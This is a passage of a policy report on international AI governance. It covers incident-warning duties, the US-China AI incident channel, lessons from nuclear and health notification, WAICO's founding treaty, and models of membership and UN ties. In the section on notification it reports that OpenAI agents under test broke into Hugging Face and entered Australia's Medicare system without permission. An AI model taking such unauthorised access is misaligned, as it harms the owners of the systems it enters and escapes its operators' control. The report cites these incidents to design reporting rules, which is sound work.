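No treaty on AI incidents obliged the United States to tell other governments about either event. Domestic reporting laws, where they exist, mostly require companies to inform national authorities. OpenAI signed the Paris Call, which includes a promise to share information on serious incidents, only in November.

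General international law contains something close to a duty to warn. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters badly damaged two British destroyers. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 because it must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. Lawyers disagree about how far this principle applies to computer networks. Even if it applies fully, a government can only warn of dangers it knows about, and in both AI cases it was a company that had the knowledge. A duty on states would therefore do little unless developers also had to tell their governments.

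Biometric Update points out that both events happened during testing, before the systems reached customers. A reporting rule that applied only after a product went on sale would not have covered them.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to discuss the risks of AI, and American and Chinese officials met in Geneva about six months later. The Americans wanted to discuss misuse, while the Chinese wanted to discuss export controls. No second meeting followed, according to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026).

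The 2026 US-China talks on AI began within trade negotiations. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The proposal excluded chip controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion in that round the first under the trade mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

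Trump and Xi approved the idea at their summit a few days later. The White House announced a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and a separate communication channel for incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Trump limited the exchange, telling reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News. Kratsios wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

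In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. According to EconoTimes, China's public summary of the September agreement did not list these subjects, so they may be American hopes rather than an agreed agenda.

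By mid-November, neither government had publicly settled three practical questions.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger for an alert is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects alerts to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's trigger would produce far fewer alerts, most of them after the damage was done.

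Triolo thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff to receive incident reports, perhaps in the existing AI institutes. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, wants any incident involving nuclear command systems to reach both countries' leaders quickly. The channel probably needs both technicians and leaders, because technicians can judge whether a log is genuine but only leaders can call off a military response.

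According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warns that without a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. A hotline also helps only if somebody answers it. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary.

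### What Shenzhen produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to the Chinese account, reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, both sides promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Daily Sabah's *Trump hails Xi summit as China quietly gains the upper hand* reported that the plan had no timetable or specific commitments. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account.

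The most concrete result was an agreement Bessent described to CNBC on 20 November. He said the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the promise. The governments have not defined a major operation or explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Under this wording, an officer who approves a machine's list of targets without reading it might count as a human being involved.

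Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but Fox News reported the same day that he said both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Back in Washington, he suggested that the United States and China could set up safeguards together, as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported.

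The Shenzhen talks produced no published trigger, staffing plan or procedure for the incident channel. They did go ahead even though the US Commerce Department had tightened chip restrictions on 16 November, which is a modest sign of progress. The earlier Geneva talks had ended after one meeting.

### How nuclear and health notification work

Governments have long had duties to warn one another about nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. Both systems provide examples of how to define the events that require a warning and of how states avoid giving one.

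The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl disaster on 28 April 1986, two days after the reactor exploded and only after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when an accident releases or is likely to release radioactive material, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another country's radiological safety. The state must then notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected "forthwith". The duty covers accidents at private companies under the state's jurisdiction, as an AI rule would need to. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

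The International Health Regulations, in their 2005 version, bind 196 states and have exact deadlines. A government must assess reports of an urgent health event within 48 hours and notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of that assessment if the event might become an international emergency. Officials answer four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
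3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

Two yeses are enough to require notification. A few diseases, such as smallpox, require it in every case.

| | Nuclear accidents | Health emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release that may cross a border and matter for safety there | Two yeses to four questions, or a listed disease |
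| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 48 hours to assess, then 24 to notify |
| Who must hear | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | The WHO |
| Other source of information | Radiation monitors abroad | Doctors, laboratories and news reports |
| Notable failure | Ruthenium over Europe, 2017 | Wuhan, 2019–20 |

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak nuclear plant is the most likely source. Russia denied that an accident there had caused it, and no government reported a release. The levels in Europe were too low to harm health, so a government could also have argued that the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident did not apply. When a duty to report depends on an incident's "significance," the state with the most reason to stay silent decides whether it must report.

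Exact deadlines did not guarantee compliance either. The WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the local health commission's website. It asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, although states are supposed to send at least a first reply within 24 hours. But the regulations let the WHO act on unofficial reports and question governments about them, so it did not have to wait for China to report the cases.

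Both systems work partly because outsiders can notice an event that a government hides. Radioactive isotopes can reveal the kind of facility that released them, and a laboratory can sequence a virus from any patient. An AI intrusion also leaves traces on the victim's computers, but they may look like those of a human hacker. Hugging Face could disclose that somebody had broken in, but OpenAI identified its own agents as responsible. AI notification therefore depends more on the honesty of the source than nuclear or health notification does.

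### A draft trigger rule

An AI rule could combine the health regulations' questions with the nuclear convention's reach over private companies:

*A developer that finds that its AI system has entered or damaged computers without permission must tell its government within 24 hours. The government has 48 hours to answer four questions. If at least two answers are yes, it notifies the affected states within another 24 hours.*

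1. Did the system act outside the limits its operator had set?
2. Has it caused serious harm, or could it soon?
3. Did it enter systems in another country, or could the effects spread there?
4. Could an affected government mistake the event for a deliberate attack?

If the system is still running outside its operator's control, the government sends an alert immediately, whatever the answers. Otherwise, it may delay the alert by at most four days.

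In the Hugging Face case, the answer to the first question is yes. Serious harm did not occur, though officials could hardly have been sure of that on 20 July. The agents entered an American company's systems, but tampering could have spread abroad because developers in many countries download models from the platform. The answer to the fourth question is probably no, because the target was not a foreign government. Since the answers to the first and third questions are yes, the United States would have had to notify other states by 24 July. The notice would have come eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, but it would have added where the attack came from.

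Without the phrase "or could the effects spread there", the United States would have owed no notice. Negotiators would probably argue over this phrase, since almost any attack on a popular online platform could affect users abroad.

The Medicare case is clearer. The agent went beyond public files, entered a foreign government's system and did something that Australian officials could easily have taken for espionage. Three answers are yes, although no serious harm occurred. If OpenAI noticed the incident in June, the rule would have meant that Australia heard by 4 July at the latest, about two months earlier than it did. If OpenAI noticed only in September, the rule would have saved a few days at most, and the main failure would have been in monitoring. A notification rule therefore also needs a duty to keep secure logs of what agents do during tests and to review them promptly.

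| Trigger | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Serious physical or economic harm, as Chan expects | No | No |
| Unauthorised access by an autonomous agent, as Triolo suggests | Yes | Yes |
| Two yeses to the four questions | Yes, if possible spread counts | Yes |

Chan and Triolo were discussing the American–Chinese channel, but the comparison shows why their disagreement matters. A trigger based on harm would not have covered two of the most useful warnings of 2026. According to Biometric Update, the UN's scientific panel called the Hugging Face attack "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people could lose control of AI.

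### False alarms, secrets and blame

A broad reporting trigger will produce false alarms. Suppose developers report 1,000 suspicious events to their governments in a year, of which 10 are serious. If officials pass on 9 of the serious events and wrongly pass on 5 percent of the other 990, foreign governments receive about 59 notices, of which about 15 percent concern something serious. If officials wrongly pass on 1 percent instead, foreign governments receive about 19 notices and nearly half are serious, but stricter screening would probably also miss more serious events.

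A small office can handle one notice a week, as long as a notice does not by itself trigger a dramatic response. States notify the WHO of events that might become emergencies, but the WHO decides separately whether to declare one, and by the end of 2024 it had declared only eight. A false alarm between the United States and China could be more dangerous, because a general might interpret an alert about an intrusion as cover for an attack. Regular practice messages would help, since staff who exchange routine messages are more likely to recognise an unusual one. Washington and Moscow have long tested their hotline every hour.

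Secrecy is a harder problem. A first notice needs to contain only the time, the systems affected, whether the AI system is still running, and a person to call. None of this reveals how the developer built the model. But the victim also wants to know how the agent got in, and the answer may describe a flaw that others could exploit. The notifying state can give these details only to the victim at first and publish them once the flaw is fixed. This is fairly easy between the United States and Australia. But if an American model broke into a Chinese network, Beijing would learn what the model can do from even the bare notice. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

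A government could also send a false alert, for example by blaming a runaway AI system after its own hackers were caught inside a foreign ministry. The receiving government would want to see the logs or have an independent evaluator examine them, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack. A state is least likely to allow this when its story is false, so a refusal would be some evidence of a lie, though an honest state with military secrets might also refuse.

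The objection with the best evidence behind it is that reporting an incident exposes the reporter to blame. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. The South African foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill in detecting new variants. A developer that reports an intrusion likewise risks lawsuits, lost customers and stricter rules, which it might avoid by keeping the intrusion secret.

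In the United States, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others since 1976. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days, but not for deliberate violations or crimes. An AI agreement could similarly provide that prompt notice of an incident is not an admission of liability, while leaving victims free to prove their case with other evidence. Such a rule would have given OpenAI more reason to contact the Australian government quickly, though the company would still have had to pay for any damage that Australia could prove.

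## Who belongs and who decides

An agreement between the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents would not have helped Australia when an OpenAI model got into its Medicare system. Like Australia, most countries use AI systems that foreign companies build, and a mistake by one of those companies can hurt them whether or not they had a say in the rules.

Proposals for cross-border AI rules offer four kinds of membership. A body can include all states, only like-minded states, or only the United States and China. It can also include companies alongside governments.

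| | All states | Like-minded club | Two leading powers | Mixed body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | G7 | American–Chinese dialogue | AI for Good Global Commission |
| Are the builders of frontier models inside? | Their governments can be | The United States is, China is not | Both governments are | Some large technology companies are, the two governments are not |
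| Do affected countries have a say? | Every government has a seat | A few come as guests | No | Only those the organisers invite |
| How fast can it act? | Slowly | Fairly fast | Fast, if both want to | Fast, but it makes no rules |
| How does it decide? | Consensus, or one vote per state | Consensus | Each side has a veto | It has no binding decisions to take |

### How many countries take part

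*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by an advisory body that Guterres had appointed, compared seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles, the Council of Europe's treaty talks and the Bletchley summit's declaration. It found that seven countries had taken part in all seven and 118 in none. Most of the 118 are in the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

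The seven countries are the members of the G7, partly because the sample included a statement by G7 ministers, which no other country could have joined. The count also omitted the UN's own work, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which nearly every country adopted. The figure of 118 is therefore good evidence that the rich countries' initiatives left out most of the world, but it does not show that 118 countries had no forum at all.

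Every UN member can now attend the Global Dialogue, which held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. By November 2026, 38 states had signed the agreement founding WAICO, the cooperation organisation that China proposed. They included Laos, Lesotho and Zambia, which had taken part in none of the seven initiatives. Membership of the bodies closest to frontier models has changed much less. Kenya is still the only African country in the network of AI security institutes, and Sierra Leone was the only African government among the nine on the Dutch list of Paris Call signatories.

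Attendance is also a weak measure of influence. At the AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026, somebody asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, how the UN could give the Global South real power over AI rules instead of "a performative seat at the table". She replied that agreement among 193 member states is "almost impossible" to reach, as Stokel-Walker reported.

### Every state at the table

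In Shanghai in July 2026, Guterres gave the main argument for universal membership. AI, he said, "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). AI's harms fall everywhere, so every government that must live with them should help write the rules. Universal membership also has a practical advantage, because it leaves no country where a developer could escape rules against dangerous models.

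So many states would have difficulty reaching decisions. Bodies of this size usually seek consensus, which in practice gives every member a veto. Suppose each state independently has a 90 percent chance of accepting a draft. The chance that all accept is then 81 percent for two states, 48 percent for seven, about 2 percent for 38 and less than one in a hundred million for 193. Real governments bargain with and copy one another, so the true odds are better, but each additional veto still makes agreement less likely.

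One remedy is a vote in the General Assembly, though it may have limited effect because the Assembly's resolutions on AI are not binding. Each state has one vote, and important questions need a two-thirds majority, or 129 votes if all 193 members take part. The 129 least populous members have roughly a tenth of the world's people, and they could outvote the United States, China and India together. The majority could create the scientific panel over American objections but could not oblige an American company to give it information.

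Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said in Geneva that binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the current political climate. Anja Kaspersen of the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards, called a treaty before the next Global Dialogue in 2027 "difficult". An all-state body is therefore well suited to hearing who has been harmed and widening support for a finished agreement, but poorly suited to drafting a limit that has to apply within a year.

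### Évian and the case for starting small

The G7 leaders met at Évian, France, in June 2026, days after the U.S. government had barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. Over a working lunch, they heard from Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and more than a dozen other AI executives. Altman asked for "an international forum for discussion" that would establish globally accepted testing standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and give nations a venue for cooperation, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI and Democracies to Cooperate* (2026).

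Other bodies have begun all three tasks. The UN panel analyses risks, the network of institutes compares tests, and several forums host discussions. The tests are not yet "globally accepted", as Altman requested, and the meeting where he made the request was poorly suited to achieving that because China was absent. Macron, the host, was appealing to democracies to work together, partly to keep advanced systems away from authoritarian governments. A forum on Macron's terms could write standards that its members accept, but it would have no obvious way to persuade China, the second-largest AI power, to accept them.

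Altman said that AI safety should not be left to technology companies. His company would also benefit from a common standard, since it could pass one accepted test instead of satisfying each country separately, but that doesn't make the idea bad. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, told AP that those present had discussed several proposals and agreed that "we need something", which suggests that they had not settled on a form.

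The best argument for a club is that seven governments with similar laws can agree sooner than 193. They may also trust one another with warnings and test results that they would not share with the whole UN. Once the rules work, the club can admit others. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the WTO, began with 23 members in 1947, and the WTO now has 166. The Nuclear Suppliers Group started with seven countries in the 1970s and has grown to 48.

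Countries that join later mostly accept rules that others wrote. A state that joins the EU must adopt all existing EU law, with temporary exceptions at most. Governments accept this because they want access to the European market, so an AI club would need to offer something comparable, such as advanced chips or early access to models. That offer would be uncertain, since at Évian even the other six G7 members could not be sure that Washington would let them use the best American models.

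A club also needs a way for new members to join, and the G7 has no application procedure. Its members admitted Russia in 1998 and suspended it in 2014 after it annexed Crimea. Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea joined some of the discussions at Évian, but as guests they couldn't block decisions or count on being invited the next year. The G7 would therefore do better to found a separate AI body with open membership rules, as it did in finance with the FATF, than to become the AI forum itself.

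### WAICO's founding agreement

On 16 July 2026, a month after Évian, 29 states signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, but no country had formally announced that it would join before the ceremony, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* has twelve Asian and ten African countries, along with Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Russia, Serbia and Venezuela. Supercar Blondie is an unlikely source, but its totals for Africa and Asia match Stan's. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Viet Nam signed on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

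The fullest account of the agreement is by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. Article 2 gives the organisation four aims:

- to develop human-centred AI that is available to everyone
- to expand cooperation and create an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI's development
- to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that lack it
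- to address the risks of AI together and promote systems that are safe, ethical and trustworthy

Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI. One of its functions is to run a platform that matches members that need AI technology with members that supply it, which will suit China's companies as well as poorer buyers.

WAICO has two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council makes the decisions and elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". It meets in plenary session, where at least two-thirds of the members must be present. It must first seek consensus, but if every effort fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

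With 29 members, 20 would have to attend and 14 of them would have to vote in favour. Magliveras gives the second number as 13, which is just short of two-thirds of 20. With 38 members, the figures are 26 and 18. Less than half of the members could therefore pass a decision at a poorly attended session, and even fewer could if some of those present abstained. China has no formal veto, though it hosts the organisation and keeps the treaty's official records.

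The importance of a lost vote depends on what the Council can decide. Magliveras thinks WAICO could issue legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. This is a generous reading, because the functions he lists are aligning strategies, building consensus and sharing good practice. Members that agreed to those functions would have good grounds to object to a binding rule.

Under Article 17, a member can leave with a year's notice. The Council sets members' annual contributions using a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten contribution classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. WAICO may also take money from companies, which don't have to be members, and from individuals and other organisations, if the Council approves and the gift doesn't distort WAICO's purposes.

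### Whether WAICO is in force

The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, and as far as public reports show, only China and Russia had consented by early December 2026. China was the first of the 38 signatories to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). A Russian decree instructs the country's foreign ministry to notify China of Russia's acceptance, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

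Klerk.ru's date of 26 November could be WAICO's own starting date only if a third state had consented by then. Unless one did so unnoticed, WAICO has still only been signed, although *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) described it as formally established in July.

The low threshold lets the organisation start quickly, but it could begin with very few members. Magliveras notes that with three members, two would make a quorum, and he fears that a single vote could then pass a decision. Two-thirds of two votes is more than one, so this could happen only if the other member abstained. But if a third state ratifies and the rest delay, China and Russia could adopt the first budget and rules of procedure by themselves.

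### Who stayed out, and why

The Business Times pointed out that no G7 or EU country signed and that the West tends to dismiss the founding as a show. Magliveras expects some states never to join because they already have binding rules, and his main example is the EU with its AI Act. This can't be the whole explanation, because China has binding AI rules, Russia has an AI law, and both signed. Article 10 opens membership to all states without criteria and doesn't require members to give up their laws.

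Political trust probably explains more. Joining would mean endorsing an organisation that one of the two AI rivals proposed, hosts and will probably help to fund. For the United States, joining would also contradict the White House's rejection of global governance. Magliveras adds that WAICO's promoters are not much concerned with Western states and want members in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

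Some observers see WAICO as an offshoot of BRICS, the group that began with Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa and has since expanded. Seven BRICS members had signed by the end of July, but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had not. India competes with China for influence among developing countries and had hosted its own AI summit in February, so it had less reason to join a Chinese-led body.

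The members have practical reasons to join. Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training places amount to only about 1,000 a year for more than 130 developing countries, or seven or eight each. But a health ministry that cannot hire anyone who understands AI may value seven trained officials more than a place in a discussion of thresholds for frontier AI.

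Brazil and Kenya founded WAICO a month after attending the G7 as guests, and Kenya also belongs to the network of AI security institutes. They evidently do not see the two groups as opposing camps, and they can pass test methods or warnings from one to the other. This overlap may be more useful than either group's hope of including every country, though it depends on the United States and China not forcing other countries to choose.

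WAICO gives a real vote to many governments that had been left out, but it does less for their citizens. A seat for Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021, may represent few of the people on whom the state uses AI, and WAICO's two organs reserve places only for governments.

### Leaving it to Washington and Beijing

Each of the two clubs contains one of the leading AI powers. An agreement between those two powers alone would cover AI developers best, since nearly all notable AI models come from American and Chinese institutions. It can also be reached quickly, as the approval of the incident channel showed. Either power can block any measure, but only the two of them have to agree.

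The two are also the least likely to agree on hard limits, and anything they did agree on would reflect their interests. With nobody else taking part to object, they might, for example, keep safeguards light on systems they export and strict on anything that could help a third country catch up.

In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a committee that included other governments. The countries without nuclear weapons then won stronger promises on access to civilian nuclear technology and on disarmament talks, because the treaty would have been pointless without their signatures. Most countries would have less leverage over an AI agreement. If it only limited the largest training runs, nearly all of which happen in the United States and China, those two countries would hardly need anyone else to sign. Other countries would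 have more leverage if the agreement also covered chip sales or models with published weights, which cross many borders.

### Companies as members

A mixed body, such as the AI for Good Global Commission, can include the people who build AI systems. The ITU's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, launched the commission in July 2026 with Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce. It has more than 40 members, including heads of state, UN officials and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Stokel-Walker found neither the American nor the Chinese government among them.

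He found no civil society or academic voices either. The signatories of an open letter to Bogdan-Martin protested that AI governance "cannot be shaped solely by state and corporate perspectives". One of them, Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, argued that groups working with vulnerable people are the first to hear from people harmed by AI. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, announced a rival event called "Not AI for Good".

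The commission's task is to expand access to AI, build trust and narrow digital divides. It is modeled on the Broadband Commission of 2010, and after 15 years of that commission's advocacy, a quarter of the world's people are still offline. The AI commission has no power to make rules, so the excluded critics did not lose a vote on any law. But the companies on it sell chips, cloud computing and network equipment, so they profit when governments decide to address a social problem with more AI. The commission needed members who might say that a particular school or clinic would do better without AI.

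The case for including companies is much stronger for rules on frontier models. Developers hold most of the evidence and know whether a proposed test is feasible, so a rule written without them may require something nobody can build. They can also change a model within a week, without waiting for a parliament to act. They will lobby governments anyway, and a formal seat at least puts their arguments on the record.

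A company that helps to write a test can steer it towards one that its own model passes. It can also ask for requirements that it already meets and a new rival does not. Company staff already lead some standards work. Arnaud Taddei, a strategist at the chipmaker Broadcom, chairs the ITU's study group on security standards. Huawei, China Mobile and the French company Thales are among the backers of a new ITU group on verifying the identity of AI agents, alongside the French and Korean governments. These people may well be the most qualified, but a law or contract can make the standards they help to write binding.

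Both sides have a point, and a treaty can satisfy them by requiring developers to supply test results and answer questions without giving them a vote on what score is good enough. The WHO's tobacco treaty goes further and requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests. That would be too strict for AI, because governments want less smoking but mostly want more AI.

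The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, lets private groups vote without giving them control. Each member country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, and each delegate votes separately. Governments therefore have half of the votes, and employers and workers have a quarter each. Adopting a convention takes two-thirds of the votes, so employers cannot block one that all governments and workers support, and governments cannot pass one without the support of at least some employers or workers.

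In an AI version, developers could take the employers' place, but it is less clear who would take the workers'. Trade union members elect their leaders, but nobody elects the charities that speak for patients or children harmed by AI, however well those charities know the cases. Most countries have no frontier developer, so their company delegates would come from firms that buy AI. This could be an advantage, because buyers want safe products and have less reason to protect the seller.

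### Bayer's proposal and human rights

The legal scholar Judit Bayer has proposed an EU-led international AI organisation whose terms would avoid contested values. This departs from the usual European approach. In the preamble to its AI convention, the Council of Europe (2024) refers to extending cooperation to other states that share its values. That convention had 21 signatories after two years, while WAICO, which asks for no commitment to democracy, gained 38 in about four months. WAICO also asks its members to do less, so the comparison exaggerates how much requiring shared values deters governments, but it clearly deters some.

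Governments gain most from agreeing on dangers they all fear. They can ban AI help with pathogens without sharing a view of privacy, elections or free speech. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, including democracies and dictatorships, and requires them to destroy their chemical weapons and admit inspectors, whatever their political system. If the EU insisted on including all of its human rights law in a treaty on bioweapons, it might lose China's signature without protecting anyone's rights.

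Human rights are at greater risk when the subject itself is contested. Each government would interpret even a neutral-sounding term such as "trustworthy" under its own law. The EU and China already disagree in this way about fairness and facial recognition. If the organisation banned AI "manipulation" without protecting political speech, a government could use the ban against its critics and claim to be fulfilling an international duty.

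The UN's 2024 cybercrime convention illustrates the risk. It lets states ask one another for electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country that punishes insulting its president with five years in prison can therefore treat the insult as a serious crime. The convention's safeguards let a state refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. But the state has to recognize that purpose, and a government that shares the requester's view of dissent is unlikely to refuse.

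Defenders of neutral terms can answer that existing human rights treaties would still apply. This is a good answer for many countries, but China, whose membership matters most, signed the main treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 and has never ratified it. If the terms did not mention rights, little binding law would protect those rights in China.

European leadership creates another problem. Suppose the organisation approves a face-recognition system as accurate and secure, and a foreign police force uses it to pick out members of an ethnic minority. The vendor could advertise the approval of an EU-led body for a use that European governments would reject at home. The organisation could limit the damage by stating exactly what each approval covers, or by refusing to assess surveillance tools.

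Leaving a contested subject out is safer than covering it in neutral words, because an omission gives nobody a new power. An EU-led organisation could take on bioweapons, uncontrolled replication and accident warnings, and leave surveillance and speech to the Council of Europe's convention and the AI Act. The EU would still have to persuade others to let it lead. It has little of the world's AI computing capacity, and countries that want training and technology can already get them from an organisation in Shanghai, which does not ask about their values either.

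## The relation to the UN and other multilateral institutions

WAICO, the American–Chinese dialogue and the EU-led organisation that Bayer proposes are all outside the United Nations. Each would still have to deal with the UN, because UN agencies already write AI standards and the General Assembly has its own process on AI. A mechanism's legal tie to the UN determines who can change its mandate, cut its budget or block its decisions.

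### Six legal forms

| Form | Example | Source of the mandate | Money | Reports to | Who can block a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ of the General Assembly | UN Environment Programme (UNEP) | An Assembly resolution | Mostly donors | The Assembly | No single state, though donors can withhold money |
| Specialised agency | WHO | Its own treaty | Members' dues and donors | Its own assembly and the UN's Economic and Social Council | No single state, but members can opt out of some rules |
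| Separate body with a UN agreement | IAEA | Its own treaty | Members' dues and donors | Its members, the General Assembly and, if necessary, the Security Council | No single state, until a case reaches the Security Council |
| Framework convention with protocols | Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | A general treaty, then one treaty for each protocol | Dues from the parties | Regular meetings of the parties | Any state, for itself, by not ratifying a protocol |
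| Independent organisation | WTO | Its own treaty | Dues based on members' share of trade | Its members | Any member, because it decides by consensus |
| Network with a host | FATF, at the OECD in Paris | A decision of its members | Its members | Its members' ministers | Any member, because it decides by consensus |

The General Assembly can create an organ by vote under Article 22 of the UN Charter, without ratification by national parliaments. It created the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI by resolution. But the Assembly can usually only make recommendations to states, and its organs have no more power over them than it does. An Assembly organ for AI could publish a test, but it could not order a developer to take it. It would also have to raise money. UNEP, for example, gets only about 5 percent of its income from the UN's regular budget and raises most of the rest from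 donors.

A specialised agency, such as the WHO, the ITU or ICAO, has its own treaty, budget and governing assembly, and an agreement with the Economic and Social Council makes it part of the UN system. Some agencies can change their rules without a new treaty. In a few fields, the WHO's assembly can adopt regulations that bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline. An AI agency with this power could lower a compute threshold every year, and the new figure would apply to every member that did not reject it in time. A government that objects can still opt out or leave. The United States rejected a set of amendments to the health regulations in July 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026.

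The IAEA is often mistaken for a UN specialised agency. Under its agreement with the UN, it reports to the General Assembly every year and can go directly to the Security Council on matters of international peace. This arrangement suits a technology that states can turn into weapons. The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 member countries and decides by vote, so neither the United States nor China can veto a finding that a state has broken its safeguards agreement.

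A framework convention lets states agree on general duties first and on strict ones later. Governments signed the Vienna Convention in 1985 without limits on any chemical, then added limits in the Montreal Protocol two and a half years later. The protocol's parties can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing countries and the others. The tighter limits bind all parties without a new ratification, but adding a new chemical requires each country to ratify an amendment.

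This procedure would suit AI thresholds. States could ratify the principle of a compute limit once and then lower the number by vote as training methods improved. But the first step can take years or fail. The Kyoto Protocol to the 1992 UN climate convention was adopted in 1997 but entered into force only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it. The convention's members have never agreed on voting rules, so they decide by consensus, and a few governments can hold up a decision that nearly everyone supports.

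An independent organisation has no obligations to the UN beyond the cooperation the two agree on. The WTO, for example, cooperates with the UN by agreement but has no duty to report to the General Assembly. WAICO also has its own founding treaty. Independence gives the founders the most freedom, and they can use it to exclude most countries.

A network needs less law than the other mechanisms. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has its secretariat at the OECD, but its own members set its recommendations and pay for the work. A network can still gain authority from the UN, as the FATF did in 2005 when the Security Council urged all states, including the many that are not FATF members, to follow its recommendations. The network of AI security institutes could develop similarly, with a small secretariat at the OECD and a UN resolution that recommends its tests to all states.

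### The Security Council

The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose obligations on every member state, and under the Charter those obligations prevail over other treaties. A substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can block it by voting against.

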